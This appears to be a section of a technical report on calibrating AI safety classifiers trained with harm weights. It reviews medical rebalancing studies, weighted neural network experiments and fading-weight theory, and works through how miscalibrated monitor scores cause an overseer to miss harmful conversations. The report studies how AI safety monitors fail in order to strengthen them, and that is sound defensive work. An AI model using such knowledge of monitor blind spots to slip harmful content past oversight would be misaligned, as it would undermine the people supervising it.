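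The proof relies on the classical result that maximum likelihood makes the most efficient use of a large sample when the model family includes the truth. For a classifier, maximum likelihood means training on ordinary log loss. The theorem covers problems in which costs and decisions change smoothly, whereas the decision here switches abruptly from allowing to blocking at a threshold. But Elmachtoub and colleagues cite similar findings by Hu and colleagues (2022) for problems where the cost is linear in the unknown quantities, as it is here. In those problems, estimating first can reach good decisions much faster if the model family includes the truth.

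### A classifier that can form only two groups

A small example shows how a harm weight can help. Of 1,000 items, 900 have a p of 0.001, 50 have a p of 0.1 and 50 have a p of 0.9. A simple classifier can divide them into only two groups, with one score for each. A miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

The classifier can put the 50 items with p = 0.9 in their own group. The other 950 items contain 5.9 harmful ones on average, so the best score for that group under ordinary log loss is 0.006. It can instead put the 900 items with p = 0.001 in their own group and give the remaining 100, half of them harmful, a score of 0.5. Separating the middle 50 items from the rest is worse under either loss. The table gives the total training losses and the total penalty for errors in the resulting decisions, counting each false alarm as 1.

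| Division | Log loss | Log loss with harm weight 20 | Decision cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the items with p = 0.9 | **52** | 401 | 123 |
| Isolate the items with p = 0.001 | 76 | **290** | **68** |

Ordinary log loss is lower for the first division, because merging items with p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 makes the probabilities much less accurate. The overseer then blocks the 50 items in the top group and allows the rest, which produces 5 false alarms and 5.9 misses. If each miss counts as 20 false alarms, the weighted total is 5 + 118 = 123. With a harm weight of 20, the training loss is lower for the second division. The overseer then blocks 100 items and allows 900, which produces 50 false alarms and 0.9 misses, for a weighted total of 50 + 18 = 68. A classifier that could tell all three kinds of item apart would also total 68, since at this ratio the overseer should block both upper kinds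 anyway.

The weighted classifier's scores, 0.020 and 0.952, are far too high as probabilities. But dividing their odds by 20 and converting back to probabilities gives 0.001 and 0.5, exactly the shares of harmful items in the two groups. The developer can therefore use severity weights to decide which distinctions the classifier learns and still report calibrated probabilities afterwards. The corrected scores add up to 50.9, the expected number of harmful items.

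However, recalibration cannot remove the merged group's grouping loss. A review team with time to read 50 items from this group would find about 25 harmful ones, compared with about 45 if the classifier had isolated the items with p = 0.9.

### Capacity, users and changing costs

The best division depends on the cost ratio. In the next table, each overseer sees calibrated probabilities and chooses the best action for their own cost ratio.

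| Cost of a miss | Cost if p = 0.9 is isolated | Cost if p = 0.001 is isolated | Cost with all three kinds separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9 | 50.9 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 34.5 | 54.5 | 34.5 |
| 9 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| 20 | 123 | 68 | 68 |
| 50 | 300 | 95 | 95 |

The two divisions lead to equal losses at a ratio of 9, where the action threshold is 0.1 and it makes no difference whether an overseer blocks the middle items. Below that ratio, a developer should group the middle items with the 900 safer ones. Above it, the developer should group them with the 50 riskier ones.

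Training with a harm weight does not locate this boundary exactly. In the example, training switches to the second division at a weight of about 6. If a developer thinks a miss is 8 times as bad as a false alarm and uses 8 as the weight, the decision cost is 57.2, compared with 52.2 under ordinary log loss. Comparing the decision costs of weighted and unweighted classifiers is therefore worthwhile even for a single user with a known ratio.

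As the last column shows, a classifier with enough capacity to separate all three kinds of item does as well as the better division at every ratio, and ordinary log loss is enough to train it. Harm weights are therefore more likely to help a small probe than a guard model with billions of parameters, although a large model may also fail to learn some distinctions if it has too few examples of them.

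Limited capacity creates a conflict when several users share a classifier. If the homework helper, with a ratio of 20, shares the weighted classifier with the adult chat service, with a ratio of 5, the adult service's weighted error rises from 34.5 to 54.5, even though the classifier's probabilities are calibrated. A tailored proper loss could give weight to both teams' thresholds, but the classifier has room for only two groups, so one team would still get the worse division. The developer would have to train two classifiers or a larger one.

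Weighting can remain worthwhile for a single user even if the costs change. If the cost ratio rises from 20 to 50, the weighted division is still the better one, and the overseer only has to lower the threshold on the recalibrated score. If the ratio falls to 5, the overseer needs a different classifier, because training has merged the items with p = 0.1 and those with p = 0.9, and no threshold can separate them.

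## Experiments that rebalance the training data

Dividing the odds of a weighted score by the weight gives back the true probability only if training has multiplied the odds by the full weight. Most experiments that test this come from medicine. Researchers who train a model to predict a rare disease often balance the two classes first, either by duplicating the records of patients who have the disease (oversampling) or by deleting records of patients who don't (undersampling).

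Both methods act like a fixed weight on the positive cases, which are sick patients in these studies and would be harmful conversations for a safety classifier. If rebalancing makes the classes equal in size, the weight is 99 at a prevalence of 1% and 9 at a prevalence of 10%.

Another popular method, SMOTE, creates new positive cases. Each one lies at a random point on the line between an existing positive case and one of its nearest positive neighbours. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34,416 works had cited the original SMOTE paper by November 2026.

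### Measuring the shift

The medical studies describe calibration with two numbers. One, the calibration intercept, is the constant that, when added to the log-odds of every score, makes the average score match the observed frequency. A negative intercept means the scores are too high. A fixed weight of w should produce an intercept of −ln w.

The calibration slope is the factor by which the evaluator would have to multiply the scores' log-odds, after allowing for a constant, to calibrate them. A slope below 1 means the scores are too spread out, with high scores too high relative to low ones. A fixed weight should leave the slope at 1 because it moves every score by the same amount on the log-odds scale.

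The test data must keep the original prevalence. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of SMOTE applications rebalance the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. The scores can then look calibrated, because the test set has the same artificial mix as the training set.

### Logistic regression shifts as predicted

The closest match between theory and measurement comes from van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They studied ordinary logistic regression, which computes the log-odds as a weighted sum of the inputs, and a "ridge" version that penalises large coefficients. They simulated 24 scenarios, one for each combination of training set size (2,500 or 5,000 patients), number of inputs (3, 6, 12 or 24) and outcome prevalence (1%, 10% or 30%). For each scenario they generated 2,000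 training sets, trained models with and without rebalancing, and tested them on 100,000 new simulated patients.

They also used the records of 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary, 658 of whom had a malignant tumour. The models estimated the probability that the tumour was malignant from the woman's age, the tumour's largest diameter and the number of small growths on it. The training set had 2,695 women, 518 of them with cancer, and the test set had 674.

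| Data | Training prevalence | Equivalent weight | Predicted intercept | Measured after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1% | 99 | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |
| Simulated | 10% | 9 | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulated | 30% | 2.33 | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| Ovarian tumours | 19.2% | 4.20 | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |

The simulated figures are medians over the 2,000 runs. An intercept of −4.5 means the scores overstate the odds by a factor of about 90. Without rebalancing, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03 in the simulations, and 0.05 and 0.06 in the cancer data. For a model of this kind, then, the shift formula is accurate enough to use. A linear probe trained with log loss is also a logistic regression, so it should behave the same way.

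### Little gain in ranking or decisions

Rebalancing did not help logistic regression rank patients. In the simulations, rebalancing never raised the median AUC, and undersampling often lowered it. In the cancer data, every version had an AUC of 0.79 or 0.80.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues got similar results by rebalancing the data and by lowering the original models' threshold from 0.5 to 0.192. At a threshold of 0.5, the ordinary model trained on the original data detected only 31% of the cancers, and 96% of the women without cancer scored below the threshold. At the same threshold, the rebalanced models detected about 70 to 75% of the cancers, and about three-quarters of the women without cancer scored below it. The results are similar because, by the shift formula, a rebalanced score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 1/(4.20 + 1), or 0.192.

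They also calculated net benefit, which values decisions at a threshold t:

Net benefit = (true positives − t/(1−t) × false positives) / N

At a threshold of 0.3, each unnecessary treatment cancels 3/7 of the benefit of a necessary one. The rebalanced models had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 0.3 and above, so treating nobody would have been better than following them. A rebalanced score of 0.3 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.09, so a doctor who means to refer women for surgery at a 30% risk would refer them at about 9%.

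Other kinds of model sometimes do rank better after rebalancing. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, simulated 18 scenarios with 2,000 datasets each and tested every combination of six learning algorithms and five ways of preparing the training data. At a prevalence of 2%, undersampling raised the median AUC of a support vector machine, which looks for a boundary between the classes, from 0.71 to 0.84, and that of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, from 0.78 to 0.82. But it lowered the median AUC of XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, from 0.82 to 0.79. Plain logistic regression reached 0.84 without rebalancing, so the support vector machine only matched a simpler model.

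Experiments on real clinical data gave similar results. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained 15 combinations of model and dataset, using ten datasets with 605,842 patients in total. AUC typically fell by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method. The one clear gain came from undersampling the data for a random forest that predicts low blood sugar in intensive care. Its AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but its Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118.

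### Flexible models can shift much less

Andersen and colleagues' results also show where the shift formula fails. The table compares the formula's predictions with the calibration intercepts they measured in six of the 15 cases.

| Outcome and model | Predicted | Original data | Undersampling | Duplication | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary disease, logistic regression | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
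| Diabetes reported in a survey, neural network | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Survival of sepsis, boosted trees | +2.53 | −0.46 | 2.54 | 2.53 | 2.54 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, AutoGluon | −3.18 | 0.20 | −3.51 | −1.36 | −2.04 |
| Death in intensive care within 48 hours, boosted trees | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

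(The sign is positive for sepsis because the model predicts survival, which is the common outcome. AutoGluon is a program that tries and combines several kinds of model.)

Undersampling produced roughly the full shift in every row, but duplication and SMOTE sometimes produced much less. The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on the formula, because its equivalent weight of 20.7 is close to the harm weight of 20 in the running example, yet duplication multiplied the odds by only about 2.5. An overseer who divided those odds by 20.7 would make them roughly eight times too low. The Brier scores also suggest that duplication caused only a small shift, since the score rose from 0.034 on the original data to 0.037 after duplication, compared with 0.155 after undersampling.

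A likely explanation is the way decision trees score patients. A tree sorts patients into small groups, called leaves, and scores each leaf by its share of positive cases. If a leaf contains only copies of one sick patient, that share is 100% whether there is one copy or twenty. Duplication therefore changes the score only in leaves that contain both sick and healthy patients. Deleting healthy patients has a different effect, because a new patient whose closest match was deleted may now be closest to a sick one. The sepsis model fits this explanation because it has only three inputs (age, sex and number of sepsis episodes), so many patients look identical and even boosted trees cannot separate the copies from healthy patients.

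SMOTE can also weaken the shift because its synthetic patients may have values that no real patient has, such as 2.6 pregnancies. A flexible model could learn to give these cases high scores without changing real patients' scores as much.

Not every case fits the formula or the explanation. For weekly low blood sugar in type 1 diabetes, the formula gives an intercept of −2.24, but XGBoost had intercepts of only about −1.0 even after undersampling. The reported prevalence of 9.6% probably does not describe the test set. If it did, forecasting 9.6% for everyone would have a Brier score of 0.087, better than the original model's 0.138. In another dataset, a logistic regression for cardiovascular death had an intercept of −3.30 on the original data and −3.29 after duplication, possibly because its original training code already gave the two classes equal total weight.

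Carriero and colleagues found a related exception in simulations with a prevalence of 20%. Random forests stayed well calibrated after duplication, although every other combination of algorithm and rebalancing method overstated the risk. But on real intensive-care records, with 976 patients for training and 33,122 for validation, the random forest trained on duplicated cases also overstated the risk. They left the cause to further research.

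### Class weights in tree ensembles

Only one of the four main studies deliberately weights the loss. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Zewen Liu (2026) trained random forests and boosted trees on five public datasets, each with 768 to 8,000 rows. One version gave each class the same total weight without changing the data. The table shows averages over all five datasets, and ECE for two of them. ECE here uses the probability of the positive class, so it captures systematic overstatement of that probability.

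| Training | AUC, all five | ECE, all five | ECE, census incomes (weight 3.2) | ECE, yeast genes (weight 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.850 | 0.052 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| Class weights | 0.861 | 0.058 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| SMOTE | 0.867 | 0.061 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Duplication | 0.863 | 0.064 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Undersampling | 0.839 | 0.186 | 0.123 | 0.395 |

Liu concludes that the damage comes from altering the data, not just from rebalancing the loss, and recommends class weights to developers who need calibrated probabilities. The results support a narrower conclusion, because duplication also alters the data, yet its average ECE is close to that of class weights. Duplication and class weights probably did little damage because they had little effect on these models. The random forests had no limit on tree depth, so most leaves would contain only one class, and a weight cannot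 change the score of such a leaf.

The clearest example is the yeast data, where a weight of 70 should have added 4.2 to the log-odds of every score and greatly inflated the low scores of most items, but the ECE rose only from 0.008 to 0.009. Applying the same weight to a linear probe would produce very different scores, because the probe cannot isolate individual examples.

Undersampling had a large effect on the same data, giving an ECE of 0.395, but the training set was tiny. The dataset has only 34 positive items, about 27 of which are available for training at a time, so undersampling leaves about 50 items. Liu attributes the high ECE mainly to this shortage, because another balanced sample of the same size gave 0.397. But that comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of balancing, since both training sets were small and balanced. If a classifier trained on balanced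 data could not tell the items apart, it would score them all at 0.5 and have an ECE of 0.486, however large its training set. Training on 50 items with the original prevalence would have been a better test.

The census data give firmer evidence. Undersampling left about 3,000 training items, and ECE still rose from 0.022 to 0.123.

### What recalibration repaired

If rebalancing only adds a constant to the log-odds, subtracting that constant should restore calibration. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues estimated the constant by fitting a new intercept to the original training data. This brought the median calibration intercepts to between −0.07 and 0.03, except for ordinary logistic regression after undersampling in the scenario with 2,500 patients, a prevalence of 1% and 24 inputs. Undersampling left about 25 sick and 25 healthy patients in that scenario. With 24 inputs, ordinary logistic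 regression can separate 50 patients perfectly, and its coefficients then grow without limit. The ridge version did not have this problem.

Carriero and colleagues used the same correction but fitted it to the validation data, which should favour it. The correction always brought the intercept to zero but left the slopes unchanged. The table gives the median slopes at a prevalence of 2% with eight inputs.

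| Model | No rebalancing | Undersampling | Duplication | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Support vector machine | 1.41 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Random forest | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

A slope of 0.25 is a serious error. If one patient scores 0.02 and another scores 0.50, the second appears to have 49 times the odds of the first, but with this slope the true odds are only about 2.6 times as high. The training sets had about 36 positive cases, and duplicating them to balance the data made each case count about 49 times, so the models probably overfitted to those few patients.

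These cases are why Carriero and colleagues warn that recalibration could not always correct the damage. They recalibrated by adding a constant to the log-odds, which cannot change the slope. A method that also fits a slope might have repaired much of the damage, but they did not test one. Subtracting ln w from a safety classifier's log-odds also shifts them by a constant, so it would leave the same kind of error. Rebalancing plus recalibration did beat the original training in a few cases, mainly for support vector machines and random forests after undersampling, as the slopes of 0.96 and 1.18 suggest.

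Liu applied the class-mix correction formula of Saerens and colleagues, which needs no extra labelled data, to boosted trees trained with SMOTE. The average ECE changed little, from 0.090 to 0.096, but on the census data it worsened from 0.035 to 0.082. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to held-out labelled data, reduced the average to 0.026.

Liu hypothesizes that SMOTE's interpolated cases break the formula's assumption that positive cases look the same in training as in real data. That may be only part of the reason, because SMOTE had hardly shifted the scores on the census data before the correction. Without a shift, dividing the odds by 3.2 turns a correct score of 0.24 into 0.09. Applying the formula to the class-weighted models would help separate the two explanations, since weighting adds no synthetic cases.

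Researchers disagree about using the formula with tree-based models, even for undersampling, where its assumption holds. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) tested a correction of this kind on logistic regression and tree-based models. The corrected models were generally better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and ranked patients equally well. But *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) concludes that developers should not use an analytic correction for tree-based models trained on undersampled data. Both findings can be true, because a correction can improve very inflated scores and still leave them miscalibrated.

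### From patients to prompts

None of these experiments used safety data. They used tables of numbers and categories with 3 to 116 columns, and nearly all the models were regressions, support vector machines or trees. The results for logistic regression should carry over to linear probes, since the mathematics is the same. The results are much weaker evidence about guard models, because the effect of a harm weight may fade in a network large enough to memorise its training examples.

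The range of weights is less of a concern, because balancing the classes gave equivalent weights from about 2 to 99, which includes most values a developer might choose for a harm weight. But the researchers set these weights by prevalence alone and nearly always balanced the classes exactly. In one exception, Liu varied the amount of SMOTE on boosted trees from none to full balance, and average ECE rose steadily from 0.082 to 0.089. Because SMOTE can produce much less than the full shift, this small rise is a poor guide to how the error would grow with a harm weight in the loss.

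None of these experiments gave more serious cases a higher weight either. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues could have done so with their ovarian tumour data. They counted borderline tumours as malignant and gave all malignant tumours the same weight in training, although invasive cancers are usually much more dangerous than borderline tumours. If they had given invasive cancers ten times the weight of borderline tumours, the scores would have mixed the probability of malignancy with its severity, and no single intercept adjustment could have corrected them.

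## Experiments that change the weights in the loss

Neural networks trained with a weighted loss follow the shift formula closely in some experiments and hardly at all in others. The outcome seems to depend mainly on how long training lasts and whether anything keeps the network from fitting every training label.

### Chest X-rays with weights of 9 and 99

The closest match is the X-ray classifier of Caplin and colleagues. They used 112,120 chest X-rays, about 1.3% of which are labeled as pneumonia, and a 121-layer image network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Because pneumonia is rare in the data, earlier researchers had trained a similar network with weights of about 0.99 on pneumonia and 0.01 on its absence, a ratio of 99 to 1. Caplin and colleagues compared this setting with equal weights and with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1.

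For each setting, they trained 400 networks on different splits of the data. Each X-ray's final score is the average of the scores from 80 networks that had not trained on it.

With a weight of 99, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 1% probability of pneumonia under the formula. An X-ray with the average probability, 1.27%, should score 0.56. Anyone who read that score as a probability would think the patient more likely to have pneumonia than not.

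To test the formula, Caplin and colleagues checked whether the scores were loss-calibrated, meaning that giving all the X-rays with one score a different score would not lower the weighted loss. Suppose 1,000 X-rays score 0.5 and 10 of them show pneumonia. With a weight of 99, those 10 count as 990, matching the 990 healthy ones, so 0.5 is the best single score for the group. If 20 showed pneumonia, they would count as 1,980 against 980 healthy ones. Changing the score of all 1,000 X-rays to 0.67 would then cut their total weighted loss from 2,052 to 1,879, so the network would fail the test.

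Caplin and colleagues sorted the X-rays into ten equal groups by score and plotted each group's average score against its pneumonia rate. With equal weights, the points lay on the diagonal. With weights of 9 and 99, they lay far from the diagonal but close to the curves the formula predicts. After the researchers applied the inverse formula to the scores, the points for every weight lay near the diagonal.

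These plots cover only part of the range. About 1,420 of the X-rays show pneumonia and each group has about 11,200 X-rays, so even if the top group contained every case, its rate would be 12.7%. The plots therefore show little about calibration for X-rays with a 50% probability of pneumonia, but they do cover low probabilities such as 1/21, where an overseer worried about misses would set a threshold.

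Single deep networks are often overconfident, and Caplin and colleagues think the good calibration is likely also due to averaging many networks. A developer who deploys one network cannot count on the same result.

### Whether a weight helps a network learn rare cases

Some developers might accept distorted scores if the weight made a network better at recognising rare harms. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) tested whether it does, using the same X-rays and weights on pneumonia of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 out of a total of 1. They used the inverse formula to turn each set of scores into probabilities, then turned those into the best scores for whichever loss graded the networks. This removes the effect of the weight on the scores and leaves its effect on what the networks learned.

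The table gives the average weighted loss in hundredths. Only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Weight used for grading | Trained with 0.7 | Trained with 0.9 | Trained with 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | **3.750** | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| 0.9 | **3.349** | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| 0.99 | **1.365** | 1.366 | 1.370 |

Training with a weight of 0.7 gave the lowest loss in every row, even when the grading weight was 0.99. If weighting helped the networks learn what matters under a given loss, the lowest figure in each row would be on the diagonal. Caplin and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that each weight is best for its own loss (p = 0.001 for all the comparisons together). They point out that a lower weight on pneumonia puts more emphasis on X-rays without it, which are far more common.

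The gap between 1.365 and 1.370 is only 0.4%, but it is more useful to compare both losses with that of a classifier that gives every X-ray the same score, which would be about 1.540. Training with a weight of 0.7 lowered the loss by 0.175 from that baseline, and training with 0.99 lowered it by 0.170, so the networks learned about 3% less from the images with the heavier weight. That difference is too small to matter in most uses, but it is the opposite of what someone would want from a heavy weight meant to teach a network more about rare cases. The comparison did not include equal weights, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better still.

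The gaps are larger when there are more than two classes. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) gave one class 99 times the weight of each other class. They compared this with training without weights and then applying the weight to the predicted probabilities. They used the 91,324 X-rays with a single label, and fine-tuned a larger pretrained network on two standard sets of small photographs. The table shows the average weighted loss over five runs.

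| Class with weight 99 | Share of images | Weighted training | Weight applied afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.3% | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 1.2% | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 2.4% | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Infiltration | 10.5% | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats, among 10 classes | 10% | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
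| Maple trees, among 100 classes | 1% | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

Networks trained without weights did better in every row, even though all the networks were graded on the loss that the weighted ones had trained on. Dropping the weights had a smaller effect on decisions. Weighted accuracy rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia, did not change for cardiomegaly or infiltration, and rose by less than 1% for the photographs.

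Part of the gap may come from calibration. Autor and colleagues graded the weighted networks on their raw scores. If those scores had drifted from the shift formula, recalibrating them could have reduced the loss without retraining the network. Averaging 80 networks made such drift less likely in the two-class experiments, but the results here come from single networks.

Autor and colleagues have a different explanation, which is that a heavy weight makes learning less rewarding. Suppose half the items in a set have a true probability of 0.2 and the other half 0.8. Under ordinary log loss, telling the two kinds apart lowers the average loss by 28%. With a weight of 99, the reduction is only 15%, because the scores that minimize the weighted loss are above 0.96 for both kinds.

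However, this depends on where the probabilities lie. If the two kinds have probabilities of 0.002 and 0.02, telling them apart lowers ordinary log loss by 7% and the weighted loss by 16%. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the weight strengthens the incentive at extreme probabilities. When harm is rare, most items have probabilities near zero, so their explanation is less convincing for a safety classifier than for a balanced set of photographs. Another possible explanation is that a heavy weight on very few examples makes training noisier. In the pneumonia row, fewer than 200 training images carried almost a quarter of the total weight.

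None of these experiments supports the claim that weighting helps a large network learn rare harms, but they don't rule out that it helps a small probe, which may lack the capacity to learn every distinction.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) trained networks to detect 25 conditions from intensive-care records and chest X-rays. Giving more weight to positive cases of the rarer conditions raised the expected calibration error from 2.08 to 4.88 and left the AUC almost unchanged at 0.74. But when the networks could refer their most uncertain cases to an expert, the average AUC on the remaining cases was higher with the weighting (0.764) than without it (0.705). This apparent benefit probably has another explanation.

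Lechuga López and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest at a score of 0.5. For a rare condition, an unweighted network gives few patients a score that high, so it mostly refers those most likely to be ill. Weighting makes a score of 0.5 correspond to a lower true probability, so the network refers different patients. Since weighting hardly changed the ranking, an overseer could probably get much of the benefit from an unweighted network by referring patients whose probability is close to the action threshold.

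### Weights that fade as training continues

In their main experiment on fading weights, Byrd and Lipton trained a network on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with weights of up to 256 on either class. According to the shift formula, a weight of 256 on dogs should make the network label a photograph "dog" whenever the probability that it shows a dog is above 1/257.

After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images labelled "dog" was no longer clearly related to the weight. Byrd and Lipton took the majority vote of nine runs for each of 17 weights, and on average 82% of these 17 votes agreed on a test image's label. Networks that differed only in their random starting points agreed 78% of the time, so changing the weight affected the labels no more than changing the starting point did.

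People can classify the photographs easily, so the true probabilities may have been too close to 0 and 1 for a weight to matter. Byrd and Lipton tested this by flipping 5% of the training labels in each class. The weights still had little effect, because the network could memorise the wrong labels too.

Byrd and Lipton found that a network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, still responded to the loss weights after 1,000 passes, but no longer did when they removed the batch normalisation. With L2 regularisation, the size of the shift depends on both the loss weight and the strength of the penalty, and they ask how a developer could know which penalty gives the right result.

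The 2025 replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, used weights of up to 128 on the same two kinds of photograph. By about the 230th of 500 passes through the training data, the networks labelled half of the test images "dog", which is the correct share, regardless of the weight used in training.

Deleting examples had a more lasting effect than weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the networks kept favouring the other, even with a weight that should have cancelled the imbalance. Undersampling also shifted the scores of tree ensembles strongly, while class weights barely shifted them in Liu's experiments.

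Both studies of the photographs counted how many images scored above or below 0.5, but neither measured calibration. A weight can still shift the scores after it stops changing those counts.

### Why the effect fades

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) attributes the fading to growth in the network's parameters. Once a network can classify every training example correctly, it can always lower its log loss by making its parameters larger, which pushes every score closer to 0 or 1.

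A classifier with one input x shows how this works. Suppose all the harmful training examples are at x = 1 and all the benign ones are at x = −1, in equal numbers, and the log-odds of the score are kx + b. A larger k always lowers the loss, so training keeps raising it. If harmful examples have a weight of 20 and k is large, the loss is close to

20 exp(−(k + b)) + exp(−(k − b))

The best b makes the two terms equal, which gives b = (ln 20)/2, or about 1.5. The score is 0.5 at x = −b/k. This boundary is at −0.15 when k is 10 and −0.015 when k is 100, compared with 0 when there is no weight. The weight adds 1.5 to the log-odds, which is half of the 3.0 that the shift formula predicts. As k grows, this addition moves the boundary less.

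Xu and colleagues prove that if a linear classifier can separate its training data, its boundary approaches the one with the widest gap between the classes for any bounded weights. The bound on the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 only halves the bound, so the weights can still affect the boundary after many steps, even if their effect will eventually disappear.

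When the classes overlap and the classifier cannot fit every label, the parameters cannot grow in this way in the directions where the classes overlap. Training has to trade errors on one class against errors on the other, so the weight permanently affects where the boundary lies. This is why ordinary logistic regression kept almost the full shift in the medical experiments. The 2025 replication shows the same contrast on two interlocking crescents of points. After 10,000 passes, the weight still affected the boundary of a logistic regression, which could not separate the crescents, but not the boundary of a small neural network, which could.

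Early stopping and strong L2 regularisation preserve the effect of weighting because they keep the parameters from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not limit their size. Xu and colleagues' theory for neural networks leaves out the constant terms that most real networks include, and their own experiments used a network with only five hidden units. The theory explains the direction of the effect well, but a developer can't use it to predict how much of the effect of a weight of 20 will remain in a particular guard model.

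### Which classifiers stay close to the formula

The X-ray results and the cat and dog results are therefore compatible. Caplin and colleagues used the loss on held-out images to decide when to stop training, applied batch normalisation and averaged many networks. The stopping rule and batch normalisation should preserve the weight's effect, and averaging reduces overconfidence. Byrd and Lipton deliberately trained far beyond the point where the network fitted its training data, often without regularisation.

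Developers usually fine-tune language models for only a few passes, which should keep them closer to the X-ray case. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. The results with the more extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle, while BERT is usually fine-tuned for three or four. However, a guard model with billions of parameters might memorise a small safety dataset much sooner.

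Newer results on text also suggest that the effect of loss weights can last through ordinary fine-tuning. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) fine-tuned classifiers for 50 passes over the training data to assign topics to news stories. On this task, reweighting the loss and oversampling rare topics each improved classification but worsened calibration. If the effect of the weights had faded completely, reweighting should have made little difference to either.

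In the same paper, focal loss improved both. Focal loss multiplies the log loss on each example by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct label, so easy examples count for less. It treats harmful and benign labels alike, but it still isn't a proper loss. In a common version, where the factor is the square of one minus the probability of the correct label, the score that minimises the expected loss is about 0.37 when the true probability is 0.2 and about 0.63 when it is 0.8. Focal loss thus pulls scores towards 0.5, which can improve the calibration of a network that would otherwise be overconfident but would worsen that of a well-calibrated one.

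Developers of safety classifiers use this loss too. *Baszta* (2026), a Polish classifier with 124 million parameters, was trained on 26,248 texts, many of them from datasets annotated only for hate. Its developers used focal weighting to deal with the resulting imbalance. Dividing the odds by a fixed number would not undo focal weighting, because the weight changes with the model's prediction.

### Correcting for a shift that has faded

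If a weight has faded, a developer who still applies the full correction can report probabilities that are too low. Suppose that, in the running example of 10,000 conversations, a harm weight of 20 has partly faded and multiplies the odds by only 5. Group 3, with a true probability of 0.06, then scores 0.24. The developer divides the odds by 20 and reports 0.016, about a quarter of the true probability. The next table shows the reported probabilities for this case, for the full shift and for a weight that has faded completely. It assumes that the scores are otherwise well calibrated, which is optimistic for a network that has memorised its training data.

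| | True value | Full shift of 20 | Partial shift of 5 | No shift left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.00005 |
| Group 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.0005 |
| Group 3 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Group 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Group 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 100 | 100 | 42 | 12 |
| Weighted total of errors | 615 | 615 | 680 | 1,210 |

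In the last row, each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 20, and the overseer blocks everything above 1/21. With a partial shift, the overseer stops blocking group 3 and misses 15 more harmful conversations. With no shift left, group 4 also gets through, and the monitor misses 60 of the 100 harmful conversations instead of 15.

Leaving the scores uncorrected would not be safe either. With the partial shift, they add up to about 250 harmful conversations, and the overseer would also block group 2, for a weighted total of 1,089. An overseer who forgets to correct a shifted score raises too many false alarms, but correcting for a shift that has faded lets harmful conversations through, which the weight was supposed to prevent.

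## How well calibrated existing safety classifiers are

Most of the guard models that researchers have audited are poorly calibrated on public benchmarks. Researchers can't yet attribute this to harm weighting, because no auditor has compared a weighted guard model with an unweighted copy, and several other causes can produce errors just as large.

### Nine guards on twelve benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested nine open guard models on twelve benchmarks of labelled requests and answers. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on requests, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on answers, at 11.4%. WildGuard's ECE varied widely across individual sets of requests, from 4.4% to 33.8%.

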